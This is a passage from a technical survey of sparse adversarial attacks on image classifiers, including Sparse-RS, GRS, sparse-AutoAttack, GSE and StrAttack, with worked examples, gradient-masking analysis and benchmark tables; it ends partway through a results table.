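Once an attack has used its whole budget, it has to remove a pixel for every pixel it adds, so it needs to predict the effects of both. For a pixel outside the support, the prediction is the gradient-times-room score $\Phi_i$, here called the add score. It assumes that every colour value moves to 0 or 1, whichever lowers the margin according to the sign of its derivative. For a pixel already in the support, the drop score is

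$$\kappa_j = -\sum_c g_{jc}\,v_{jc},$$

where $v_{jc}$ is the present change to colour $c$ of pixel $j$. This is the pixel's estimated contribution to the attack, or how much the margin should rise if the pixel returns to its original colour.

Suppose the attack has changed a grey pixel, with all three colour values at 0.4, to magenta, with values of 1, 0 and 1. The changes are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.6. If the derivatives at the current image are −2, 1 and 0.5, the drop score is 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.3. The red and green changes help the attack, while the blue change slightly hinders it.

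### Predicted and true effects

The paper tested both scores by pausing a gradient-guided search on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models just before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, it took 64 images that were still correctly classified and ran the network to measure how the margin changed when each unchanged pixel was added to the perturbation or each changed pixel was removed, one at a time. It then compared these changes with the scores' predictions.

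The table shows the correlations just before step 1,000. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and a negative value means the predictions tend to be backwards. "Amount" compares the predicted and true changes themselves, while "order" compares only their rankings. Nine of the CIFAR-10 models come from RobustBench and are trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations. Zhong and Liu trained two others, sAT and sTRADES, against Sparse-PGD.

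| Models | Adding a pixel: amount | Adding a pixel: order | Removing a pixel: order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, nine RobustBench models | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four robust models | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

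The gradient is a weak guide to which pixels to add on the RobustBench models and a misleading one on sAT and sTRADES. On the robust ImageNet models, it is almost no help in choosing which pixel to add but is quite useful for choosing which to remove. The bound doesn't explain this difference, since adding and removing a pixel can involve equally large changes. Part of the reason may be that the search has already selected the 50 changed pixels for their effect, while many of the 50,126 others probably have almost no effect, so ranking them would mean ranking tiny differences.

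An attack that always picks the highest-scoring pixel depends on the top of the ranking, where the results on ImageNet were even worse. The next table shows the average effect of adding a pixel from the top 0.1% by add score, which is about one pixel per image on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet.

| Model | Predicted change in margin | True change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations | −0.461 | −0.072 |
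| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 perturbations | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient overestimated the effect of perturbing pixels five- or sixfold, but the highest-ranked pixels were still useful. On the two ImageNet models, perturbing the highest-ranked pixels increased the classifier's margin on average. The pixels with the largest derivatives in these models also have the least linear effects. Some of them still lower the margin, so the ranking has some use, but an attack has to check each one.

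### Random search

Sparse-RS avoids these errors by not using the gradient at all. It starts with k random pixels and gives each a random extreme colour, with every colour value at 0 or 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick some of the changed pixels at random and return them to their original colours.
2. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
3. Run the network on the new image.
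4. Keep the new image if the loss the attacker is minimising has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

The number of pixels swapped shrinks on a fixed schedule. In the version tuned for robust models, it starts at 80% of the budget and ends at a single pixel. Every image the attack tries uses the whole pixel budget, so no projection undoes its changes.

Blind swaps can work because the test in step 4 lets their gains accumulate. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, that each lowers the margin by the same amount, and that an attack with a budget of 20 pixels needs ten of them. When the support contains no helpful pixels, a random swap adds one with probability 50/1,004, so the first takes about 20 attempts. Later ones take longer, because a swap may remove a helpful pixel and fewer are left to find, but the tenth takes about 45 attempts. The total is about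 300 steps. An attack that accepted every blind change would need all ten to be in the support at the same time by chance, which would take tens of millions of steps.

*Sparse-RS* gives a formula for the harder case in which every pixel in the support must be helpful. With the same numbers, filling all 20 places from the 50 helpful pixels takes about 2,070 steps on average. Both calculations assume that pixels act independently, which is a fair approximation for one swap at a time. In the measurements above, the summed effects of adding one pixel and removing another had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the effect of doing both together.

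In its original tests, Sparse-RS beat the gradient-based attacks of its day. With 50 pixels and 10,000 runs of the network, it left an ordinary VGG ImageNet classifier wrong on 98.2% of images. PGD0 reached 87.0%, and a version of JSMA that uses the cross-entropy gradient reached 42.6%.

### Sparse-AutoAttack and gradient masking

Sparse-PGD later outperformed random search on some models but not on others, so Zhong and Liu combined them in sparse-AutoAttack. The ensemble runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail on it.

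*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures compute in units of 10,000 forward passes per image. Each of the two versions of Sparse-PGD uses 3 units and Sparse-RS uses 1, so an image that survives all three attacks uses 7. On a weak model, the first attack succeeds on most images and the later attacks skip them, so the average is much lower. On sTRADES, where most images survive, Zhong and Liu measured 148 minutes for 1,000 images, about the same as the total time for running the three attacks separately.

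The need for an ensemble is clearest on the models trained against Sparse-PGD. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly when the attack can change up to 20 pixels.

| Model | No attack | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 84.5 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 |

Sparse-PGD alone would make sAT seem about twice as robust as it is. This is gradient masking, in which a gradient is uninformative or misleading even though successful perturbations exist. The 2026 paper reports 75.4%, 75.0% and 35.2% for sAT under the same attacks on a different selection of test images, so the gap does not depend on one group's experiment.

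Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) describe a more extreme case in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. They trained a model on perturbations made with a single step of Sparse-PGD. The model correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images perturbed by the same one-step attack, but 0.0% under sparse-AutoAttack. It was robust only to perturbations of the pixels that the one-step attack selected.

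Zhong and colleagues also scaled the one-step perturbations down. At a fifth of their strength, accuracy fell to 69.1%, so the same pixel changes that helped the classifier at full strength harmed it when they were smaller, a reversal the curvature bound allows. No strength came close to the ensemble's result, and the ensemble's perturbations lay at very different pixels. They concluded that the attack failed mainly because it chose the wrong pixels, not because it changed them by the wrong amount. In their theoretical analysis, the loss is also more rugged when the number of changed pixels is limited. But the analysis treats the loss as a function of the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about the input gradient.

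There are two explanations for why gradient masking is so common in sparse attacks, and both can be true. Zhong and Liu attribute it to the shape of the allowed set, because keeping only k pixels often moves the perturbation in a direction quite different from the gradient. The 2026 paper attributes it to accepting every step, since an attack that checks each step can still work with a bad gradient. The negative correlations on sAT and sTRADES show that the gradient itself is also misleading there, regardless of how the attack uses it.

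The gradient's reliability for removing pixels was a good indicator of which attack won. The drop score's correlation with the truth was at least 0.36 on the five CIFAR-10 models where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won. This makes sense because Sparse-PGD updates its pixel scores with the same product of derivative and change as the drop score.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

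The new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), makes swaps and tests each new image as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to propose better swaps. Its five rules are based on the measurements.

The search should accept a swap only if it lowers the margin. The gradient's predictions of how much a swap will change the margin are poor on every model, but one forward pass gives the true value. A bad prediction can then waste a step but can't increase the margin.

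The add ranking is best followed loosely. GRS draws pixels at random, with each pixel's chance proportional to $e^{z/T}$. Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average, and the temperature $T$ controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. GRS uses $T = 4$ for new pixels, which makes a pixel two standard deviations above the average 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one, compared with 7.4 times at $T = 1$. A very high $T$ would give every pixel the same chance, as in Sparse-RS, and a $T$ near zero would always pick the highest-ranked pixels.

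The looseness limits the damage from a bad ranking. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the swaps that work score half a standard deviation below average. At $T = 4$, the attack finds a swap that works at least 86% as often as blind search, but at $T = 1$ the guarantee drops to 37%.

On the robust ImageNet convolutional networks, a few pixels have enormous scores, so the distribution is far from a bell curve. Even at $T = 4$, about a fifth of the draws on these networks fall on the top 1% of pixels. At $T = 2$, the search effectively chooses among one to three pixels out of 50,126. In trials on two of the networks, lowering the temperature for new pixels from 4 to 1 raised the share of images still correctly classified from 7.4% to 13.0% on one network and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

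Following the drop ranking more closely works better on the robust ImageNet models. GRS removes pixels with low drop scores and uses $T = 1$. At this temperature, removing these pixels loses 35% to 37% less margin than removing random ones, compared with 13% to 14% less at $T = 4$. The setting is wrong for sTRADES, where the ranking is inverted and removing low-scoring pixels loses about 50% more margin than removing random ones.

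An attack can set each new pixel's colour from the signs of its derivatives and leave it unchanged afterwards. Choosing a colour requires only three signs at one pixel, whereas choosing a location requires comparing thousands of pixels, each with its own error. The signs gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. A version that spent a quarter of its steps on further colour changes was no stronger.

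GRS keeps a list of the pixels it has tried and does not propose them again until a swap succeeds. A failed swap leaves the image and its gradient unchanged, so without the list GRS would keep proposing the same few pixels. Without the list, in trials on two ImageNet models, choosing new pixels by gradient was about one point weaker than choosing them at random. With the list, it was stronger by 1.4 points on one model and 0.2 points on the other.

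The complete attack works as follows:

1. Choose k random pixels, give them random colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Set the number of pixels to swap with a schedule like that of Sparse-RS.
3. Draw that many new pixels by add score and that many old ones by low drop score, skipping any on the list. If either group has too few pixels left, clear the list first.
4. Put all the drawn pixels on the list.
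5. Return the old pixels to their original colours and give the new ones the colours that the signs indicate.
6. Compute the margin and the gradient of the resulting image. If the margin is lower, keep the image and clear the list. If not, go back to the previous image.
7. Stop when the classifier makes an error or the iterations run out.

The earlier three-pixel example, with a budget of two, shows how a swap gets past the obstacle that stops small steps. With $a$ and $b$ white, the margin is 0.2 and the derivatives for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −1, −2.6 and −2.5. The drop scores are 1 for $a$ and 2.6 for $b$, so GRS removes $a$ with a probability of 88%. It adds $c$ in the same step, and the margin falls directly to −1.3. If it removes $b$ instead, the margin rises to 0.3 and GRS rejects the swap. The score for $b$ is far too high, since removing $b$ alone would raise the margin by only 0.8,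 but the scores still rank the two pixels correctly, which is enough for choosing one to remove.

### Comparison with other attacks

The main comparison covers 18 settings: 13 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, and five ImageNet models with a budget of 50 pixels. Every attack ran for 10,000 iterations. GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 settings. It was significantly stronger in eight and significantly weaker in one, with no significant difference in the other nine. The statistical test compares the number of images that only GRS broke with the number that only sparse-AutoAttack broke. Two of the eight wins are narrow, with counts of 28 against 13 and 50 against 30.

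The table gives the percentage of images still correctly classified in five of these settings, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the result for the better of its two versions.

| Model and budget | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | σ-zero | PGD0 | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 5 pixels | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 61.1 |
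| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, 20 pixels | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 perturbations, 20 pixels | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 15.1 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 pixels | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT transformer, 50 pixels | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 55.1 | 58.6 |

The comparison restricted GreedyPixel to the k pixels ranked highest by the clean image's gradient. Although the attack used the target's own gradient and tested colours on the target, it left 48% to 69% of images correctly classified on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models. This restriction is somewhat harsh, since Wang and colleagues designed the attack to skip pixels that don't help and continue down the list. A fairer test would let it continue until it had changed k pixels.

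σ-zero is also at a disadvantage, because Cinà and colleagues designed it to minimise changed coordinates, while this comparison limits changed pixels. This may account for part of its weak results on CIFAR-10, though the comparison doesn't show how much. On two robust ImageNet models it was level with GRS despite the handicap, leaving 8.1% and 6.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 7.7% and 6.7%.

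GRS uses 3 units per image, compared with up to 7 for the ensemble. In a timing test on three CIFAR-10 models, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while the ensemble's three attacks took an estimated 527 to 699 seconds in total. But the test ran all three attacks on every image. In normal use, the ensemble drops each image as soon as one attack succeeds, so GRS saves less time than it did in the test, especially on weak models.

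Another test gave the search almost the same budget as the ensemble. It used GRS₀, an earlier version of the search that follows the drop ranking loosely, keeps no list of tried pixels and uses a quarter of its steps on colours. GRS₀ and the later version perform equally well on CIFAR-10. At 6.9 units, GRS₀ was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight of the 13 settings, about equal in four and weaker in one.

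The ensemble remains useful alongside GRS. On the CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ2 perturbations in the table, the ensemble left 4.7% of images correctly classified and GRS left 6.4%, but only 3.9% were classified correctly under both. On XCiT, combining the two reduced the share from 26.4% to 23.4%. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore use the combined result when enough compute is available.

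### What the gradient contributes

Making GRS accept every swap instead of checking the margin had a far larger effect than any other change. The share of images still classified correctly rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. On sTRADES, it rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, so the attack had almost no effect.

Tests on five CIFAR-10 settings replaced parts of GRS₀ with the random choices of Sparse-RS. Random colours weakened the attack by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Random locations weakened it by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and this effect was significant in three of the five settings. Without the gradient, the attack was 1.3 to 5.9 points weaker. The attack therefore gained more from using the gradient's sign to colour a chosen pixel than from using the gradient to rank all the pixels.

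Even these figures may overstate the gradient's value, because a step without it needs only a forward pass, which takes a third of the computation. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving when the comparison ended at 10,000 steps, and it could have run for 30,000 with the computation GRS used. A longer run would show how much of GRS's lead comes from better proposals and how much from extra computation. They also found that Sparse-PGD is far ahead of Sparse-RS below about 1,000 iterations on most models, so the gradient is most useful when an attack has to be quick.

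Some of the other evidence is also limited. The closer drop ranking, the list of tried pixels and the decision to leave colours alone performed best in a comparison of nine variants on just two ImageNet models. They brought similar gains on new images and on other robust ImageNet models, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The final version of GRS ran with only one random seed on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 100 pixels on the ordinary ImageNet model, the ensemble was significantly stronger than GRS, leaving 0.3% of images correctly classified compared with 0.9%.

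*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not explain the results on sTRADES. The add and drop rankings are both backwards on this model, the signs pick the best colour no more often than chance, and the loss test rejects gradient-guided swaps more often than blind ones. Yet GRS was 3.4 points stronger than Sparse-RS, a highly significant difference. The list of tried pixels can't be the whole reason, because GRS₀ has no such list and did equally well. Replacing its locations or its colours with random choices made it weaker, so the gradient apparently helped. The measurements cover single changes at two early moments of the search, and the gradient may be more useful later, when few good swaps are left.

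## Growing neighbourhoods around selected points

The sparse attacks described so far can change pixels anywhere in the image. Other attacks keep the changes together, either by growing a region around a few seed points or by dividing the image into regions and choosing among them. Possible reasons for this are that scattered extreme pixels are easy to see, that neighbouring pixels may have similar gradients, and that a change spread over a region can be smaller at each pixel.

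### Are neighbouring points better targets?

Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2023), in *GSE*, an attack that grows regions, argue that most sparse attacks limit only the number of changes and so tend to leave pixels that stand out, such as a bright red one on a dark green background. Heshmati and colleagues instead consider scattered changes good for staying invisible, and group pixels mainly to show which areas of an image a classifier depends on. Both groups judge visibility by the number and size of the changes rather than by asking people to look, so the disagreement remains open.

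The claim about gradients is plausible for convolutional networks. Each unit in the first layer takes its input from a small square of pixels, so neighbouring pixels affect the margin largely through the same units. A pixel next to one with a large derivative is therefore likely to have a sizeable derivative too. Its sign is harder to predict, because a unit that detects edges assigns weights of opposite sign to pixels on either side of an edge. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have margin derivatives of −3, −2, 2 and −1. If an attack changes each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin, the predicted margin falls by 0.8. If it brightens all four by 0.1, the predicted fall is only 0.4. An attack that changes whole regions uniformly therefore needs neighbouring derivatives to be similar in sign as well as in magnitude.

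An attack can spread a change over any set of points, whether or not they are adjacent. Suppose a row of eight greyscale pixels has gradient magnitudes of 1, 9, 1, 0, 4, 5, 4 and 0, and the margin is 1.8. Changing the three pixels with the largest magnitudes (9, 5 and 4) by 0.1 each brings the predicted margin to zero. The best three adjacent pixels (4, 5 and 4) must each change by 0.14. An attack that starts from the pixel with the largest magnitude and adds the pixels on either side (1, 9 and 1) must change each by 0.16. Under the linear approximation, requiring the points to be adjacent can never reduce the change needed, and growing a region from the best single point doesn't always find the best region.

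Heshmati and colleagues' attack, ATOS, allows a test because one version counts pixels and another groups them. They ran each version with and without a penalty on the largest change. The table gives the average number of pixels changed in untargeted attacks, with the average largest change in brackets. All of these attacks succeeded on every image.

| Model | Scattered, no penalty | Grouped, no penalty | Scattered, with penalty | Grouped, with penalty |
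|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 6 | 15 | 48 (0.032) | 101 (0.033) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 98 | 666 | 739 (0.019) | 1,342 (0.026) |
| ImageNet, ViT-S/16 transformer | 211 | 860 | 459 (0.021) | 1,249 (0.029) |

Grouping multiplied the number of pixels by 2.5 to 6.8 without the penalty and by 1.8 to 2.7 with it, but did not reduce the largest change. Heshmati and colleagues tuned each version separately, so the exact ratios depend partly on their settings, but the direction is the same in every row and agrees with the linear calculation.

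Grouping therefore restricts the attacker. This restriction makes sense when the threat is local, such as a sticker on a road sign, and attacks confined to a preset patch are even more restricted. A classifier that withstands grouped changes to 50 pixels may still fail when the 50 pixels can lie anywhere.

### A local search that uses only outputs

An early attack searched near its previous changes without using any gradient. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, began by changing single random pixels. When they allowed values far outside the valid range, almost 80% of the pixels they tried in CIFAR-10 images could each cause an error alone. This fits the linear picture, in which one point is enough if it can move arbitrarily far. To stay within the valid range, the attack has to choose its pixels more carefully, and for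 this they designed a local search:

1. Take a random 10% of the pixels as candidates.
2. Give one candidate at a time a strong test colour, run the network and record the probability of the correct class.
3. Change the five pixels whose test colours lowered this probability most.
4. Stop if the network now makes an error.
5. Otherwise, take as new candidates all pixels in the squares that extend five pixels in every direction from those five, and return to step 2.

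The search stops after 150 rounds, so it changes at most 750 pixels. After changing a pixel, it does not change that pixel again for 30 rounds, which prevents it from returning to the same few sensitive pixels. It also adjusts the strength of the test colour, raising it when the network's probability for the correct class is still close to 1 and lowering it when that probability is already low.

Each test measures a pixel's true effect, including any curvature that a gradient would miss, but the test colour differs from the colour the attack uses. The images are normalised to a range from a negative minimum to a positive maximum. The attack multiplies each colour value of a chosen pixel by 1.5, and out-of-range results wrap around to the other end. With a range from −1 to 1, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.6, a value of 0.8 becomes −0.8 and a value of 0 stays at 0. A pixel whose values are near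 0 can therefore do well in the test but hardly change in the attack.

The method also runs the network many times. Each square contains 11 × 11 = 121 pixels, so five squares need up to 605 runs per round, though fewer when the squares overlap. A single backward pass would give a derivative for every pixel.

On CIFAR-10, the local search raised one network's error rate from 11.7% to 97.6%, and its successful perturbations changed an average of 3.75% of the pixels, or about 38. On ImageNet, it raised the error rate of a 19-layer VGG network from 46.4% to 72.1% by changing 0.55% of the pixels, or about 276. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel, raised that network's error rate to 85.1% but did worse than the local search on three smaller networks.

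Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared the pixels their search chose on ImageNet with a saliency map that ranks pixels by their largest derivative. About 23% of the chosen pixels were in the top 10% of the map, compared with the 10% expected from random choices, but most were outside that top 10%.

It is less clear that searching nearby helped, because the search was compared only with the fast gradient sign method, not with a version that drew its candidates from the whole image. On CIFAR-10 the search was hardly local, since one square covers 12% of the image and five can cover more than half. On ImageNet five squares cover at most 1.2%, so locality could matter much more there.

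### GSE: lowering the penalty near changed pixels

GSE uses the gradient to find its seeds and to decide which of their neighbours to include. The first of its two phases chooses the region, and the second finds a small perturbation inside it.

The first phase minimises the attack's loss plus a penalty on the square roots of the changes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+w) + \sum_i \lambda_i \sqrt{|w_i|},$$

where $w_i$ is the change to coordinate $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is that coordinate's own penalty weight. With all weights equal to 1, a change of 0.4 to one coordinate costs 0.63, while four changes of 0.1 cost 1.26. An ℓ1 penalty would charge 0.4 for both. The sum of square roots is known as the ½-quasinorm penalty, after the quasinorm from which it comes, and it favours a few larger changes over many small ones.

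Each iteration takes a gradient step and then applies the penalty exactly. If the gradient step would bring the change at a coordinate to $u$, and the step size is $s$, the attack picks the value $w$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12 (w-u)^2 + s\lambda_i\sqrt{|w|}.$$

Sadiku and colleagues use a known formula for the solution. It returns exactly zero unless

$$|u| > \tfrac32 (s\lambda_i)^{2/3}.$$

Just above this threshold, the attack keeps two-thirds of the proposed change, and for larger values it keeps nearly all of it. A coordinate can't enter with a tiny change, so GSE, unlike σ-zero, doesn't need a separate rule for deleting small changes.

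At the start, all penalties are equal and all changes are zero, so the size of a proposed change is the step size times the derivative. Only the coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes therefore pass the threshold. GSE first searches for the largest penalty at which the initial step changes anything, and then for a penalty at which the attack succeeds. Because the seeds are ranked by gradient alone, their selection ignores how far each pixel can still move within the valid range.

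After every iteration, GSE updates the penalties in four steps:

1. Make a mask with a 1 for every pixel that has changed in any colour and a 0 for the rest.
2. Blur the mask with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of the entries around it. Call the result $M$.
3. Where $M$ is not zero, divide the pixel's penalty by $1 + M$.
4. Everywhere else, divide the penalty by a fixed number $q$ of at most 1, which raises it or leaves it unchanged.

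### One round with one seed

Suppose the first step changes a single pixel and all penalties are 1. As in Sadiku and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, $q$ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.05. The blur uses a 3 × 3 kernel with 1/4 in the centre, 1/8 beside it and 1/16 at the corners. Before the update, a proposed change is kept only if it exceeds 0.204.

| Pixel | Blurred mask | New penalty | New threshold | Change in threshold |
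|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.175 | −14% |
| Beside the seed | 1/8 | 0.89 | 0.188 | −8% |
| Diagonal to the seed | 1/16 | 0.94 | 0.196 | −4% |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 1.11 | 0.218 | +7% |

The thresholds change less than the penalties because they depend on the penalty to the power of two-thirds, but the change can already reverse which pixel GSE selects. Suppose the next gradient step would change the pixel on the right of the seed by 0.19 and a pixel on the far side of the image by 0.21. With the old threshold of 0.204, GSE would have rejected the neighbour and accepted the distant pixel. With the new thresholds it does the opposite, although the distant pixel has the larger derivative.

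Now that the seed and its right-hand neighbour have both been changed, the region can spread. The next update divides both their penalties by 1.375, because each pixel counts towards the other's average. The pixel two places to the right of the seed has a penalty of 1.11 from the first round. The same update divides this by 1.125, bringing it to 0.99, just below its starting value.

The updates also accumulate. If the seed stayed the only changed pixel for ten rounds, the threshold for the pixels beside it would fall by 54%, while the threshold for distant pixels would double. A distant pixel would then need a proposed change more than four times as large as a neighbour's. Inside a solid block of changed pixels, the blurred mask is 1, so penalties there halve every round.

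A neighbour still remains at zero if its derivative is too small. GSE also resets a rejected coordinate to zero, as PGD0 does, so the pixel can enter the perturbation later only if its derivative grows or its threshold falls.

The value of $q$ controls how strongly GSE discourages new seeds. On CIFAR-10, Sadiku and colleagues set it to 0.25, which quadruples every distant pixel's penalty in each round. In the example, the pixel two places to the right of the seed would have a penalty of 3.6 instead of 0.99 after the second update. The early choice of seeds therefore matters much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

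### The second phase

The first phase lasts 30 of the 200 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. GSE then fixes the region as all coordinates whose penalty is lower than it was at the start. After the first update in the example, the region would be the whole 3 × 3 block, even though only the seed had changed. After the second, it would also include the pixel to the right of the block.

In the remaining iterations, GSE drops the square-root penalty and minimises

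$$\mathcal{L}(x+w) + \mu\|w\|_2$$

inside the region, with every other coordinate fixed at zero. Under the linear approximation, the ℓ2 penalty shares the change among the pixels in proportion to their derivatives, so the seeds would normally still change most. GSE uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent for this, a version of gradient descent that also carries over part of the previous step.

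A drawback of dividing GSE into phases is that the second phase can't add pixels. If the early seeds were poor, GSE can only find the best perturbation for the pixels already selected, or start again with a different penalty.

### What GSE achieves

Sadiku and colleagues use three measures of how localised a perturbation is: the share of pixels changed, the number of clusters (connected groups of changed pixels), and the number of patches touched. They find the number of patches by sliding a small square over every position in the image and counting how often it contains a changed pixel. Ten changed pixels in a block touch far fewer patches than ten scattered ones.

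The table compares untargeted attacks on 10,000 images from each collection. StrAttack divides the image into windows. FWnucl limits the nuclear norm of each group of pixels, which is small when the changes in the group follow a simple pattern. All averages cover only successful attacks.

| Model and attack | Success rate | Share of pixels changed | Clusters | Patches touched | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
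| CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, GSE | 100% | 4.1% | 1.7 | 177 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, StrAttack | 100% | 11.5% | 7.5 | 428 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, FWnucl | 94.6% | 44.9% | 2.0 | 594 | 2.01 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, GSE | 100% | 1.8% | 8.4 | 3,428 | 1.50 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, StrAttack | 100% | 8.1% | 15.3 | 11,693 | 2.31 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, FWnucl | 47.4% | 15.4% | 3.8 | 16,345 | 1.81 |

The shares are calculated from the published pixel counts. For GSE on ResNet-50, the paper's text gives 0.5%, but its count of 1,629 pixels is 1.8% of a 299 × 299 image.

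The number of clusters alone is not enough to compare attacks. FWnucl has the fewest clusters on ResNet-50, but they cover 15% of the image. GSE does well on all three measures, and its changes are moderate. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 size of 0.80 spread evenly over 42 pixels would be about 0.12 per pixel, with the three colours combined. GSE was also about five times as fast as StrAttack on ResNet-50, taking 3.2 seconds per image compared with 15.2.

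Targeted attacks need much larger regions. GSE changed an average of 13.4% of the pixels, in about 15 clusters, when attacking ResNet-50 with random target classes. An untargeted attack on a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 perturbations changed 15.9%, nearly nine times as many pixels as on the ordinary model, and succeeded on 98.5% of images. A perturbation of that size is still grouped, but it is hardly confined to a small region.

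Sadiku and colleagues varied the length of the first phase on 1,000 ImageNet images to see what growing the neighbourhoods contributes. The attack succeeded on every image at every setting.

| Rounds of growing | Pixels changed | Clusters | Patches touched | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,260 | 16.3 | 3,529 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 1,558 | 8.1 | 3,356 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 1,433 | 4.4 | 2,656 | 1.44 |

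When the number of growing rounds rose from 10 to 100, the number of clusters fell by almost three-quarters, while the ℓ2 size stayed the same and the number of pixels rose by 14%. This is the best evidence in the paper that pixels near an effective seed are reasonable targets, because otherwise replacing distant clusters with neighbours should have required larger changes. But even the shortest run includes ten rounds of growing, so the test only measures how much merging clusters enlarges the perturbation. Grouping pixels in the first place may enlarge it much more, as it did for ATOS.

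Sadiku and colleagues also claim that their perturbations help explain the classifier. They compute a saliency map like JSMA's and measure how much of the perturbation's ℓ2 size lies in the most salient pixels. GSE scored higher than StrAttack and FWnucl, and all three scored higher than the scattered attacks PGD0 and Sparse-RS. However, the map is itself a gradient ranking of single pixels at the clean image, so a high score means only that the perturbation agrees with that ranking.

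### Windows fixed in advance

GSE finds the shape of its region as it runs. StrAttack, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, instead chooses among square windows whose positions are fixed from the start. It minimises the loss, the squared ℓ2 size and a penalty that adds up the Euclidean lengths of the changes in all windows:

$$\sum_{G} \|\delta_G\|_2 ,$$

where $\delta_G$ is the part of the perturbation inside window $G$. There is also a cap on every coordinate.

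These terms are hard to minimise together, so StrAttack keeps a separate copy of the perturbation for each of them. It solves each part with a simple formula and repeatedly pulls the copies towards agreement, a technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers. The gradient of the loss enters through one copy, and another decides which windows to use. If that copy proposes changes $c_G$ in a window, the new changes are

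$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\theta}{\|c_G\|_2}\right) c_G ,$$

where $\theta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.25 and each window has four greyscale pixels. If the proposed changes in a window are 0.3, 0.4, 0 and 0, their length is 0.5, so the attack halves them to 0.15 and 0.2. If they are 0.1 in all four pixels, their length is 0.2 and the attack sets the whole window to zero. A small change can therefore remain nonzero if other changes in its window are large, whereas in GSE every coordinate has to pass its own threshold.

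The drawback of fixed windows is that the penalty depends on where their borders fall. A 2 × 2 block of pixels, each changed by 0.1, has a penalty of 0.2 if it fills one window exactly. If the block moves one pixel diagonally, each pixel falls in a different window and the penalty doubles to 0.4, although the perturbation looks the same. Overlapping windows reduce this dependence, but StrAttack then needs a copy of the perturbation for every window, which takes far more memory.

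Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which has no grouping term. Both attacks reached the randomly chosen target class in every attempt.

| Images and attack | Coordinates changed | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack with overlapping windows | 562 | 7.1 | 0.328 | 0.047 |
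| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
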